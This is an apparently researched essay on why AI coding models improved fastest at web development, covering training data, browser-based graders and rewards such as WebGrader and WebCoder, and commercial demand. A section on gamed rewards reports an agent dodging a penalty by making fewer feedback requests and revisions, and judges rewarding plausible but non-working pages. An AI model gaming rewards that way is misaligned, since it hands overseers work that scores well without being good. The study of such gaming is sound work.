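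To make such borrowing easier, Lozhkov and colleagues compiled about four million programs from 11 languages into LLVM, a lower-level code that many compilers share, and trained StarCoder2 on the originals paired with the compiled versions. They hoped the model would link an unfamiliar construction in a rare language to a familiar one in a common language. StarCoder2-15B matched or beat DeepSeekCoder-33B, a model more than twice its size, in D, Julia, Lua and Perl, although it was worse in the most common languages. The shared code may have contributed, but so may the 600 or so less common languages in its training data.

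Real examples still matter, even when there are very few. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) studied languages with almost no public code. Of the methods it first compared, continued pretraining on whatever code existed worked best. Transferring the ability to follow instructions to the newly trained model then raised pass@1 by another 12% on average, with the largest increase, 33%, for the language Gleam.

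These results suggest that a language with little public code need not stay far behind for long. Transfer works best for features that languages share, such as loops, functions and ways of organising a program. Even for a model that writes flawless C, transfer cannot supply facts missing from the training data, such as which pin a factory's engineers connected to the emergency stop.

### The case of Qt

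Developers who build desktop software with Qt can use C++ and also QML, Qt's own language for describing windows and their contents. The press-counter takes only a few lines of QML, with one block for the button, one for the number, and an instruction to add 1 to the number at each click. That instruction is written in JavaScript, so a model trained on web code has already learned part of QML.

The company wanted to advise its customers on which model to use. *Which is the best LLM for QML code completion?* (Schneider, 2025) describes a test in which models fill gaps in QML programs. In some of the 100 tasks the gap is a word or line, and in others it is a whole function or object, such as a tooltip or the right-hand side of a heart shape. The code had to pass Qt's automatic checker, and a person also judged whether it made sense. For example, a model might write code that runs without an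 error but prevents the user from clicking in a text box, because it lays an invisible mouse-sensing area over the box to detect the pointer.

Schneider recommended Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, among the commercial models. The best free model that companies could run themselves was CodeLlama 13B-QML, a version of an older Meta model with extra training in QML. Schneider said Qt's training data came from its online documentation and courses. This fits the research on rare languages, where a modest amount of well-chosen material helped a model that could already program.

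Other models' training data also included QML. Lozhkov and colleagues list Qt's documentation site among the websites from which they collected material for StarCoder2, although they used Trafilatura to extract it. One reader of Schneider's post reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave more correct answers after receiving a book on QML. This suggests that the model lacked information rather than ability, but it is only one person's impression. The test had no matching web tasks, so it cannot show how far QML was behind, and the models are now nearly two years old.

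### Making web pages for training

When examples are scarce, developers can try to make more, which is particularly easy for web pages. In 2024 researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released WebSight, a set of about two million web pages with a screenshot of each. One language model generated ideas for websites, a second wrote the code, and a browser rendered the pages for the screenshots. A model can learn from these pairs to write the code for a page from an image of its design.

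Other researchers later built Web2Code, which combined newly generated pages with improved versions of older datasets and added questions about the pages' content. WebCode2M instead used about 2.5 million real pages from Common Crawl. This recovered some of the markup that text extractors discard, and gave models examples of untidy human design as well as pages generated by a language model.

Browsers make screenshots of web pages easy to produce. A page needs no compilation, one browser can display millions of pages in turn, and browsers usually show something even if the HTML contains errors. A C++ program that uses Qt must compile, find its libraries and start before there is a window to capture. A microcontroller has no window, and a photograph of the board would reveal very little about its program.

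Even on the web, these pairs teach layout much better than behaviour. A screenshot of the press-counter shows a button and a zero, but not what happens after a click. To learn that, a model needs examples of working scripts or some way to try out the page.

### Old habits and similar designs

Abundance also has disadvantages, because a model learns what is common, and much of the common code on the web is old. Ten years ago, many programmers would have written the press-counter with jQuery, a library that made up for differences between browsers. Browsers have since removed most of those differences, but the old examples are still online and far outnumber examples of a feature added last year. This would explain Viscomi's complaint about outdated JavaScript.

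Training data also affects visual design. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models given no style instructions produce pages with the typeface Inter, purple gradients on a white background and little animation. The company attributed this to the safe design choices that dominate the training data. Generated training data can make pages more uniform still. All the pages in the generated dataset WebSight use Tailwind, a popular set of ready-made styles, so training on them exposes a model to Tailwind more often than real websites would.

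Programmers' choices add to the effect. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* reports that AI tools now influence which languages and frameworks developers pick, as happened when Cursor moved to React. Code written with these tools may become training data for later models, and it is already a large part of new work. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

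This is all compatible with the explanation from training data. If models reproduce the most common habits in web code, including the bad ones, they must have learned a great deal from it. But the amount of data then predicts how easily a model produces a typical page rather than how well it builds an unusual one.

### Plentiful before the recent gains

Timing is a more serious problem. Kocetkov and colleagues had already found more than nine terabytes of HTML when they finished downloading their repositories in June 2022. Most of the progress on SWE-bench's visual JavaScript tasks has come since 2024, so the abundance of training data cannot explain it alone. There is more public code today, but the formula implies that adding to an already large supply has little effect.

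Larger models are one possible answer, since they may learn more from the same code, but they would widen the gap between two languages only if they helped one more than the other. The formula adds the terms for model size and data, so if both languages had the same exponents and constants, a larger model would reduce the loss by the same amount in each, even if one had a hundred times as much data. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that Python gained more from model size than Rust. They describe this as a general pattern in which interpreted languages, including JavaScript, gain more than compiled ones. This could make models improve faster at front-end work, but the experiments measured the prediction of code rather than whether the code worked.

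The old data may also have made newer training methods effective. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Pretraining on plentiful web code would have brought models to that point earlier for web pages than for microcontrollers, and developers could then have improved them further by scoring the rendered pages. If so, the data would account for the models' initial ability at web development, but much of their progress since then would have come from this scoring.

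## The explanation from checking pages in a browser

If much of the recent progress came from scoring rendered pages, web development would owe its lead to how easy pages are to check.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Writing the code behind a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. For example, checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

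Wei calls a task "verifiable" when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely follows the quality of the solution, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Neural networks learn through small adjustments, and these conditions let developers make many of them, each carrying a lot of information. Wei thinks this speed of iteration is why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

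Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with earlier computers. In the 1980s, computers took over work that people could specify as exact rules, such as bookkeeping. Neural networks can take over work whose results people can verify, because training can then improve those results directly. For other work, developers have to hope that the model applies what it learned elsewhere, or use weaker methods such as imitation. On this view, a model can learn web development both by imitating the large amount of existing web code and by practising on pages that can be checked in a browser.

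Neither author measures the effect. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved them so far. But Wei also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. Progress on hard-to-check tasks would then have gone mostly unrecorded, so the solved benchmarks cannot show that progress on those tasks was slower.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests makes a program quick to check. Web pages need this preparation too, because a browser only shows what a page does, and somebody still has to decide what it should do.

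### One check of the press-counter

*WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes an automatic grader for websites. Suppose a user asks for a page that counts button presses and keeps the count when it reloads. A language model reads the request and lists what the user must be able to do: press the button and see the number go up by one, then reload the page and see the same number. For each item, it writes down the starting conditions, the actions and the required result. It makes this list before it sees the website's code, so a missing button counts as a failure instead of being left out of the test.

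The grader then builds the project, turning its source files into ones a browser can load, and starts a small web server. It opens the page in a headless browser, which works like an ordinary one but shows no window. A script written for Playwright, a tool that controls browsers, then uses the page as a person would.

The script finds the button and the number in the DOM, the browser's machine-readable record of the page. It reads the number, clicks the button and reads the number again. Then it reloads the page and reads the number a third time. A click can take at most 7 seconds and a whole sequence at most 20, so a frozen page cannot delay training for long. Meanwhile, the grader takes screenshots and records error messages and any data the page has stored in the browser.

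A language model compares this record with the required results and passes or fails each item. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, rates the page's appearance. The reward combines the two:

R = 0.7 × 5I + 0.3 × A

I is the weighted share of required behaviours that passed, from 0 to 1, and A is the appearance score, from 0 to 5. A good-looking counter with A = 4 might count correctly but lose the count when the page reloads. If both behaviours have equal weight, I is 0.5 and the reward is 1.75 + 1.2 = 2.95. An uglier counter that does both, with A = 2, gets 3.5 + 0.6 = 4.1, so training favours it.

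Chen and colleagues used this reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The model wrote 32 websites for each of 100 updates, 3,200 in all, and the grader gave 12,124 verdicts on individual behaviours. Only about 3% of the verdicts were inconclusive because of grader errors.

### Tests, likeness and opinion

Three different checks vary in how far their results can be trusted, but people often treat them as one because they all start by opening the page in a browser. A check is verifiable in the strict sense if repeating it gives the same answer and that answer settles whether the program does what somebody asked.

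A functional test comes closest to a strict check. If a script clicks a counter three times and then finds 3 in the DOM, it shows that the counter works for three clicks, and anyone can run it again. The choice of tests is less certain. Keles, a writer on verification whom Wei recommends, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. For example, a test of three slow clicks would miss a counter that skips a number when the clicks come quickly. Chen and colleagues also use language models to plan the tests and judge the evidence, so their grader is only partly strict.

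A page's likeness to a reference image can be calculated, for example by comparing the pixels of two screenshots. The calculation gives the same answer every time, but it needs a picture of the correct page, which exists only when the task is to copy a design. It also measures only appearance, so a perfect visual copy of the press-counter would get full marks even if its button did nothing.

A vision-language model can grade a page without a reference image and notice that the text is hard to read, but its opinion is not verifiable in the strict sense, and it may grade the same screenshot differently the next time. *WebCoder* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation for the judge used in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated grades of one screenshot had a standard deviation of 0.074. Taking the median of three grades reduced it to 0.019, but this does not help if the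 judge consistently overlooks a fault.

### How WebCoder scores a website

Dou and colleagues used all of this to train WebCoder, an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The agent can edit files, run commands and call a tool that builds the project and produces a screenshot. In some training tasks, it has to copy a page from an image, and in others it has to build a site from a written description. In later tasks, it has to copy a page and then extend and change it.

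The reward for a finished project is:

R = G × Q

G is 1 if the project builds, has a page to open and renders in a browser, and 0 otherwise. Q is a score from 0 to 1 on a weighted checklist. The formula multiplies the two, so a well-designed site that does not build scores 0.

The grader calculates 60% of Q. When the task is to copy a page, it compares the pixels of the agent's page with the reference image. When the task is a written description, it searches the DOM for the required sections and counts their contents. A vision-language model supplies the other 40% by scoring a screenshot, in steps of a quarter, on qualities such as layout and content. The grader also deducts 0.1 if the agent runs out of time.

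In one task, the agent had to copy a page that included a picture of a phone. Its best attempt scored 0.920 on the pixel comparison and 1.00 from the vision-language model:

Q = 0.6 × 0.920 + 0.4 × 1.00 = 0.952

The project ran, so G was 1 and the reward was also 0.952. The worst attempt stretched the phone and made the page about 18% too long, which gave it a pixel score of 0.659. The vision-language model deducted a quarter of the marks for visual fidelity, but these make up only 30% of its grade, so the grade fell only to 0.925. The reward was 0.6 × 0.659 + 0.4 × 0.925 = 0.765. The pixel comparison accounts for 0.157 of the 0.187 difference between the two attempts, and the model's grade for only 0.030.

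This reward has a serious weakness when the task is given as a written description. The vision-language model grades functionality from the screenshot, without clicking on anything. A page meant to count button presses could therefore earn full marks even if its button did nothing.

### Dividing the credit

A reward for the finished project does not show which steps were useful. The typical session in the first part of WebCoder's training took 153 turns, and some of them may not have helped even when the final site was good.

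The training method first compares the agent's eight attempts at each task. It subtracts the average reward of the eight from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. The result, called the advantage, is positive for attempts that were better than average. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat the choices in those attempts.

Dou and colleagues then adjust the advantage for each stage of the attempt. A new stage begins whenever the conversation grows too long for the model and the software replaces the earlier parts with a summary. At each of these points, they estimate how much of the task is complete. If the task gives a written description, they measure what share of the expected content appears in the text of the page the agent last fetched from its own site. If the task is to copy an image, they score the source files instead, for example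 by how much code the agent has written and whether it has added styles.

Suppose an attempt has three equally long stages and an advantage of 1. The estimate is 0.2 at the start of the first stage, 0.6 at the start of the second and 0.5 at the start of the third, so the agent made progress and then broke something. Ignoring a small discount for later progress, each stage's bonus is the last estimate, 0.5, minus the estimate at the start of that stage. The bonuses are 0.3, −0.1 and 0. Subtracting their average, about 0.07, gives adjustments of +0.23, −0.17 and −0.07, so the stages have advantages of 1.23, 0.83 and 0.93. The average is still 1, but the first stage gets more credit and the second, in which the agent broke something, gets less.

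### What WebCoder gained

Dou and colleagues tested WebCoder on their own benchmark, Webdev-Bench, and on an outside benchmark, Vision2Web. Webdev-Bench has 40 projects, each with four or five requirements that the agent receives one at a time. An AI judge then operates the finished application and grades it against a hidden checklist. A requirement counts only if every item under it gets the top grade. In one project, WebCoder passed 21 of 22 items but failed a whole requirement because a price of $344.31 appeared as $344.30 followed by a long string of decimals.

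The training raised the score on Webdev-Bench from 64.8 to 72.8. The score for interactive behaviour rose most, from 79.8 to 90.8, although the reward didn't measure interaction. This may be because the agent became more careful in general. The score for sites built from written descriptions rose from 57.2 to 70.0, while the score for changes to existing projects stayed at 89.1.

Human judges saw a smaller difference. Professional annotators compared 40 pairs of finished projects and preferred WebCoder's in 13 cases and the original model's in 10, with 17 ties. But they worked from screenshots, so they may have missed improvements in how the projects behaved.

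On Vision2Web, which asks for working copies of websites with several pages, the average of the visual and functional scores rose from 41.1 to 62.4. Most or all of this gain came from an increase in the share of sites that started, from 48.5% to 80.3%, because a site that fails to start scores zero on everything. Dividing each average by the share that started gives about 85 for the original model's working sites and 78 for WebCoder's. This calculation is rough, because some sites have more pages and tests than others, and the additional sites may have been harder. It suggests that the training mainly taught the agent to deliver a site that runs, which is what G rewards.

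The ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes, fit this interpretation. Without the division of credit among stages, the average fell to 52.6 and the share of sites that started fell to 66.7%. When training used only the beginning of each long session, they fell to 54.9 and 72.7%. Dividing each average by the share of sites that started, as before, gives 79 and 76, close to the full method's 78. Neither experiment removed the screenshots or the vision-language model, so WebCoder's results do not measure how much the screenshots helped.

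### What screenshots add

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model as the main source of reward. The model receives three screenshots, taken when the page has loaded and one and two seconds later, so that it can detect some movement. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench, where a different vision-language model scored the results. The visual reward alone raised the score from 21.59 to 24.89 out of 100.

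That comparison is between a trained model and an untrained one, so some of the 3.3 points may come from practice with any sensible reward. Li and colleagues did not test this by training a version on a reward without pictures. The visual reward also had mixed effects on behaviour. On a set of web tasks with unit tests, it lowered Qwen's pass rate from 65.0% to 63.25% but raised Llama-3.1-8B's from 57.5% to 61.75%.

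The check also took a fair amount of computing power. Li and colleagues used 64 graphics processors, half of them to run the vision-language model, and each training step took 80 minutes.

*WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of visual feedback more cleanly. Its system writes a website and runs it. A vision-language model then comments on a screenshot, and an AI agent clicks through the site to test it. With DeepSeek-V3 writing the code, the system passed 52.6% of test cases, compared with 20.8% for an earlier system called Bolt.diy. But a version that received only the messages from running the code passed 45.9%, so most of the improvement came without visual feedback.

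| Feedback while working | Test cases passed | Appearance, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from running the code | 45.9% | 3.0 |
| Comments on screenshots as well | 46.6% | 3.6 |
| Results of clicking as well | 49.9% | 3.4 |

The screenshots made the pages look much better but hardly changed whether they worked. The clicking tests improved function more but slightly worsened the appearance, probably because the agent sometimes damaged the design while repairing the code. The rest of the rise to 52.6% came from returning to an earlier version after repeated errors and keeping the best version at the end.

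### Feedback in training and feedback at work

Every version in that table used the same model, with no further training. The model just had more information about the site it was building. Ng had this use of the browser in mind when ranking front-end work first.

Lu and colleagues also used the scores as rewards to train a model with 7 billion parameters. The model passed 38.9% of test cases after imitating examples from a stronger model. Further training raised this to 40.2% with only the screenshot score, 40.4% with only the clicking score, and 45.4% with both. The gain from using both was more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Each score may correct the weaknesses of the other, but the larger gain could also be partly luck, since the paper reports one result for each version.

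ReLook allows a direct comparison of the two uses. The fully trained model scored 27.88 when the vision-language model could comment on its pages. Without comments or screenshots, it scored 25.44, compared with 21.59 before training. Training therefore accounted for 3.85 of the 6.29 points gained, and live feedback for the other 2.44. Live feedback also increased the time per request from 18 seconds to 123.

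An agent that has a browser does not always use it well. Midway through the first part of WebCoder's training, rewards on copying tasks fell. The agent wrote the words "check" and "reference" more often than before, but it took screenshots of its site in fewer sessions (66.9%, down from 79.8%). In one session, it repeatedly cropped the reference image and opened the result, although the software was withholding the images and returned only a notice. The agent never replaced the placeholder page and earned a reward of 0.031.

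### Gamed rewards and mistaken judges

Training makes a model better at earning the reward, whether or not its websites improve. To stop an agent from making its pages worse, Li and colleagues penalised any revision that scored lower than the previous version. The agent avoided the penalty by making fewer requests for feedback and fewer revisions. They then replaced the penalty with a rule that discards any revision that is not an improvement, which raised the score by 2 points.

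They also gave no reward to a page that failed to produce a valid screenshot, which added about 1 point. Without that rule, the judge might have rewarded code that looked plausible but did not run. G in WebCoder serves the same purpose. *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (Dong, 2026) also multiplies a visual score by 1 if the code runs and by 0 if it doesn't. All three methods guard against the judge's mistakes with a simple mechanical test that is harder to fool.

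A page that renders can still be faulty. To test their grader, Chen and colleagues planted 160 faults in copies of 20 working websites. One faulty site has a form for adding a record to a table. When the user submits it, the site displays a message that the record "Test Record" has been added successfully, but the table still has four rows. A judge that sees only the message would pass the site, but the script fails it because it counts the rows.

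Graders varied greatly in how many of these faults they caught:

| Grader | Faults caught | Working sites accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 20% | 90% |
| AI agent that clicks through the site | 60% | 80% |
| First version of the scripted tests | 65% | 80% |
| WebGrader | 85% | 95% |

The clicking agent does roughly what Wei's layperson does, and it missed two in five of the faults. It is easy to see that a site like Instagram broadly works, but much harder to confirm that every part does. Even the best grader missed 24 of the 160 faults. A grader that misses a fault during training rewards the model for a feature that doesn't work.

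A judge that works from pictures can also score visible flaws too leniently. In WebCoder's training, the vision-language model gave 0.925 out of 1 to the copy that was about 18% too long, while the pixel comparison gave it 0.659.

ReLook's judge has better support. According to Li and colleagues, ArtifactsBench found that the judge agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. But a reward has to be accurate across thousands of pages, including unusual ones that could earn a high score without being good.

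### Whether text does more than pictures

The script that counted the table's rows did not need an image of the page, because the DOM contains the rows as text. The browser may therefore be useful mainly for what a program can read in it, with images of the page mattering less.

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence. They trained the same model several times with the same tasks and number of attempts, changing only the reward. The model had already imitated 600 websites written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 before these runs. The first two columns of results come from WebGen-Bench, where an AI agent tests the sites, and the last comes from a separate benchmark that uses fixed browser scripts.

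| Reward | Functions that work | Appearance, out of 5 | Scripted tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 33.6% | 2.19 | 25.6% |
| Clicking agent | 42.0% | 3.15 | 33.9% |
| Clicking agent and appearance | 42.7% | 3.43 | 29.3% |
| First scripted tests and appearance | 44.1% | 3.46 | 33.5% |
| WebGrader's tests and appearance | 52.0% | 3.48 | 39.9% |

Adding a score for appearance to the clicking agent's verdict made the sites look better but barely changed how many functions worked, and the sites passed fewer scripted tests. Replacing the first scripted tests with better ones increased working functions by almost 8 points but hardly changed appearance. The researchers appear to have trained each version once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the gain from better tests occurred on both benchmarks.

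Most faults in a site's behaviour are also invisible at first. Chen and colleagues planted 160 faults in the code that controls behaviour. Only 19 were immediately visible, and the rest appeared only after some interaction. A larger share of ordinary mistakes would probably be visible, because they aren't confined to that code.

WebCoder also relies heavily on text. For sites built from a description, 60% of the checklist comes from the DOM. WebCoder divides credit among stages using only page text and source files, and removing this division of credit lowered the score by 9.8 points.

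The contrast between text and pictures is only partial, because the clicking agents use vision-language models and WebGrader's record includes screenshots as well as the DOM. WebGrader gives explicit evidence, such as a row count, priority over weak visual cues. It is fairer to say from these results that testing what a page does improves its behaviour more than judging how it looks does.

Pictures matter more when the task is to match a design. Dong trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write a page's code from a screenshot, and scored how closely the result resembled the original. Imitating examples raised the score from 72.1 to 77.0. Guidance from the correct HTML brought it to 78.6, and a reward for likeness brought it to 80.0. Dong's full method, which detects visible defects such as overlapping elements and traces them to the responsible lines of code, reached 82.6. For charts,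 however, the correct code helped slightly more than the likeness reward (77.0 versus 76.2).

Imitation contributed about as much as practice in Chen and colleagues' experiment. It raised the share of working functions from 14.9% to 33.6%, and practice with WebGrader then raised it to 52.0%. This supports the idea that examples bring a model to the point where rewards become useful. The share of the model's sites that rendered properly rose from 62% after imitation alone to 100% after practice.

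These experiments show that browser checks can improve web development, but they used fairly small models and only web tasks. Comparing the web with other kinds of software would require similar training on those kinds. The checks give the web no obvious advantage over Python, since developers can test most Python code without a browser, and models have improved at repairing Python about as fast as at repairing front-end JavaScript. An advantage over desktop and embedded software is more plausible. If it exists, it probably comes more from the DOM than from screenshots, because any operating system can screenshot a window.

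## The explanation from commercial demand

Data and checks make it possible to improve a model at web development, but a company still has to choose to do so. On this explanation, AI companies worked on web development more than on other kinds of software because more customers wanted it.

Many businesses want a website, an online shop or an internal dashboard, and far fewer want code for a washing machine. Web application builders such as Bolt and Lovable turn a written description into a working site, so they can sell to people who cannot program. When one of these builders runs on another company's model, both companies gain if the model gets better at building sites. Websites are also easy to show. A company can put the press-counter on a public page and send anyone the link, but to show the embedded version it would have to mail a circuit board or film one.

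If commercial demand explains the faster progress, we would expect people to ask models for a lot of web work, AI companies to put unusual effort into it, and the demand to have come before the improvement.

### What people ask for

The most direct figures come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic (2025) used an automated tool to sort 500,000 coding interactions from 6 to 13 April 2025 by language and topic, giving equal weight to its chat service, Claude.ai, and its coding agent, Claude Code. JavaScript and TypeScript made up 31% of requests and HTML and CSS another 28%, compared with 14% for Python.

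The share is smaller when the same interactions are sorted by task. Building parts of user interfaces accounted for 12%, and building web and mobile apps for 8%. General tasks such as debugging were counted separately, and much of that work was probably in web languages too.

Conversations with ChatGPT are very different. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) studied 587,568 conversations that included code, all from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Web design was the most common topic at 9.6%, just ahead of machine learning at 8.7%. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) counted the languages in an earlier release of WildChat.

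| Conversations | Period | JavaScript | HTML | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, earlier release | April 2023 to May 2024 | 8% | under 6% | 26% |
| ChatGPT, later release | April 2023 to July 2025 | 7% | 3% | 20% |
| Claude | April 2025 | 31%, with TypeScript | 28%, with CSS | 14% |

Some of this gap comes from how the code was counted. The ChatGPT figures rely on the language labels attached to blocks of code, and they don't include any coding agent. The products also differ. At least in the earlier release, the chatbot could return only text, whereas Claude.ai can display a finished page beside the conversation. Anthropic notes that this feature, called Artifacts, probably inflates its HTML figure slightly. People who wanted websites may also have chosen Claude because it was already good at building them, which would make the high share partly a result of the model's ability.

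The two ChatGPT rows overlap, so they are weak evidence about change over time, but they show no sign of a rapid shift towards web development. They do suggest that desktop software was a minor use, since C++ and C#, two of its main languages, ranked below HTML.

Anthropic's figures leave out business accounts and the API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their own products. In a separate report from September 2025, Anthropic found that front-end code for web applications made up 6.0% of API requests and the design of web interfaces 1.8%. Together, these are roughly 18% of the computing and mathematical work, which made up about 44% of API traffic. Interfaces and apps had a similar share of coding interactions on Claude.ai and Claude Code, at 20%, although the categories don't match exactly. Other API categories, such as login systems and databases, must also include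 some web development.

Later editions don't give the web's share. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February, and that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API. In the newest edition, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), code and technical work make up about a sixth of conversations in the chat service and Cowork, an agent for general office tasks. That count leaves out Claude Code, where much of the programming now happens. The April 2025 figures are therefore still the best available for the web, though they are 20 months old.

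In the June edition, the kinds of Claude Code work that decline most at weekends, and so are presumably most tied to people's jobs, include back-end architecture, data storage and fixing the connections between programs. The examples don't include front-end work. This complicates the commercial argument, because businesses may be paying for the back end of web development at least as much as for the pages users see.

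### What companies say and what outsiders infer

AI companies say little about how they divide their training effort. In its announcement of GPT-5.4, OpenAI did write of "a particular focus" on creating and editing spreadsheets, presentations and documents, but these are office tasks rather than web development.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a guide called *Designing delightful frontends with GPT-5.4*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes a prompting playbook that helps designers get better frontend results*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model tends to produce generic designs without clear instructions, and advises users to settle the colours, typefaces and layout first. The guide shows that OpenAI cares about the quality of front ends, but advice on writing prompts isn't evidence of how much OpenAI trained the model to build them. Banani's *Does GPT 5.4 Deliver Delightful UI/UX?*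 reports that OpenAI said it had trained the model to avoid weak visual hierarchy, meaning pages on which nothing stands out as most important. That account is second-hand, and Banani sells a tool for designing interfaces.

The most specific claim about training for front ends comes from outside the companies that build the models. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6. It reported "a clear increase in RL [reinforcement learning] training objectives" that use screenshots, rather than scripted tests in a headless browser, to improve front-end styling.

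Kan and colleagues report this as a change they noticed while using the model, and they cite no statement from Anthropic for it. Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.7 also accepts images at a higher resolution, and a model that sees screenshots more clearly may rely on them more often even if its rewards have not changed. If Kan and colleagues are right, the extra training probably improved the look of pages more than their behaviour, since Lu and colleagues found that comments on screenshots had that effect.

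### Buying copies of websites

People often take reports about copied websites as evidence that AI companies are investing in web development. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, describes start-ups that build near-perfect replicas of popular sites for AI training. One of them, AGI, copied United Airlines' site so closely that the airline's lawyers sent a takedown notice. AGI has also cloned Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail.

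These replicas train agents to use websites, not to build them. An agent told to book a particular flight, for example, learns over many attempts which clicks lead to a booking. Developers want to run thousands of agents at once, and AGI's founder, Div Garg, says a real site would block them.

In another SemiAnalysis report, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) put the usual price at about $20,000 per website and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds for its ChatGPT Agent. The newsletter writer andersonbcdefg says that leading AI companies regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for clones of Linear and Salesforce, more complicated products that businesses use to track projects and customers. All these figures come from outsiders.

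This kind of training could still help with web development. A coding agent that has learned to operate an online shop should be better at testing a shop it has just built. But this is a side effect, and the same skill would also help it do office work in a browser.

The environments in which models practise writing code are better evidence. Kourabi and Patel say that these are in the highest demand, and believe that companies have bought failed start-ups just to get their private code. But their main example of how to make such environments, SWE-rebench, consists of Python tasks. Kan and colleagues report that in every week of the three months before late April 2026, at least one major AI company released a new model version built for coding. Both reports show that companies are putting a lot of effort into programming, but not that they put more into web development than into Python.

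Other things besides customer demand influence this spending. Kan and colleagues say that Google had a budget of at least $100 million in 2025 for science and mathematics questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that tests specialist knowledge. Very few customers need answers to such questions. One explanation Kan and colleagues give for this budget is that executives want a single number to prove they are doing their job.

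### How use feeds back into training

Popular tasks expose more of a model's failures, so demand can improve a model at web development even if its developers never decide to favour the web. Suppose users ask for a page that counts button presses, and keep complaining that the count is lost when the page reloads. The developers learn what people expect and where the model falls short. They can turn the request into a training task, with a test that the count survives a reload. The next model is trained on this task, does better, and attracts more people who want web pages.

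The size of this effect depends on how many people ask as well as on how often the model fails. A company might receive a million coding requests a week, of which 590,000 concern the web and 10,000 concern embedded software. If the model failed on 10% of the web requests and 50% of the embedded ones, the company would see 59,000 web failures and 5,000 embedded failures. It would then have nearly 12 times as much material for improving the model at web development, even though the model is already better at that.

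Coding agents have made this material much richer. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 81% of conversations consisted of one request and one reply, so they don't show whether the code worked. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The sessions averaged about 13 prompts, and users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns.

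Such records can also be scored automatically. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic used a language model to check about 400,000 Claude Code sessions for signs of success, such as passing tests, saved changes and explicit approval from the user, and signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts and objections. Anthropic used these signs to study how people work with the agent and doesn't describe using them for training, but they are close to what could serve as a training reward.

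Kourabi and Patel give Cursor and Windsurf, two companies that make AI code editors, as an example of the whole loop. They say carefully selected user data lets these companies train competitive models of their own without the resources of a large AI company.

Public votes provide similar information about web development. To create the separate rankings in Code Arena, Arena analysed more than 250,000 web-development prompts from five months. In about 29% of them, users asked for something modelled on a known product, company or interface. The share of prompts for marketing sites, data dashboards and consumer apps grew, while the share for games and simulations fell. A company whose model loses votes on dashboards knows to work on dashboards next, but nobody runs a contest of this size for microcontroller code.

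Developers also need to be able to reproduce the failures. They can reproduce a fault in a web page within seconds, but may need an identically wired board to reproduce one in an embedded program. Each report about the web is therefore more useful for training.

### Which came first

Commercial demand and models' ability at web development have probably increased each other, so it is hard to say how much of the progress began with demand. The usage figures would look the same if models had become good at web development for other reasons and people had then started using them for it.

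Anthropic leans towards this second reading of its data. In its September 2025 report, it found that businesses used Claude more for tasks that cost more to run, and concluded that businesses probably favour work where the models are already strong and the savings are large. It also took the similar mix of occupations on Claude.ai and the API as a sign that the models' abilities drive adoption. But these comparisons cover a single period, so they cannot show whether the abilities or the adoption came first.

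What people use language models for can change within months. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Models improved over those months, so people may have moved on to work that had become possible, but new kinds of customers could also explain the change.

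The early ChatGPT data also count against the idea that demand for websites first put web development ahead. Up to May 2024, more than three times as many conversations contained Python as JavaScript. A company that trained its models on what its users requested most would have begun with Python. This fits the benchmark results from 2024, when systems were much better at fixing Python than visual JavaScript.

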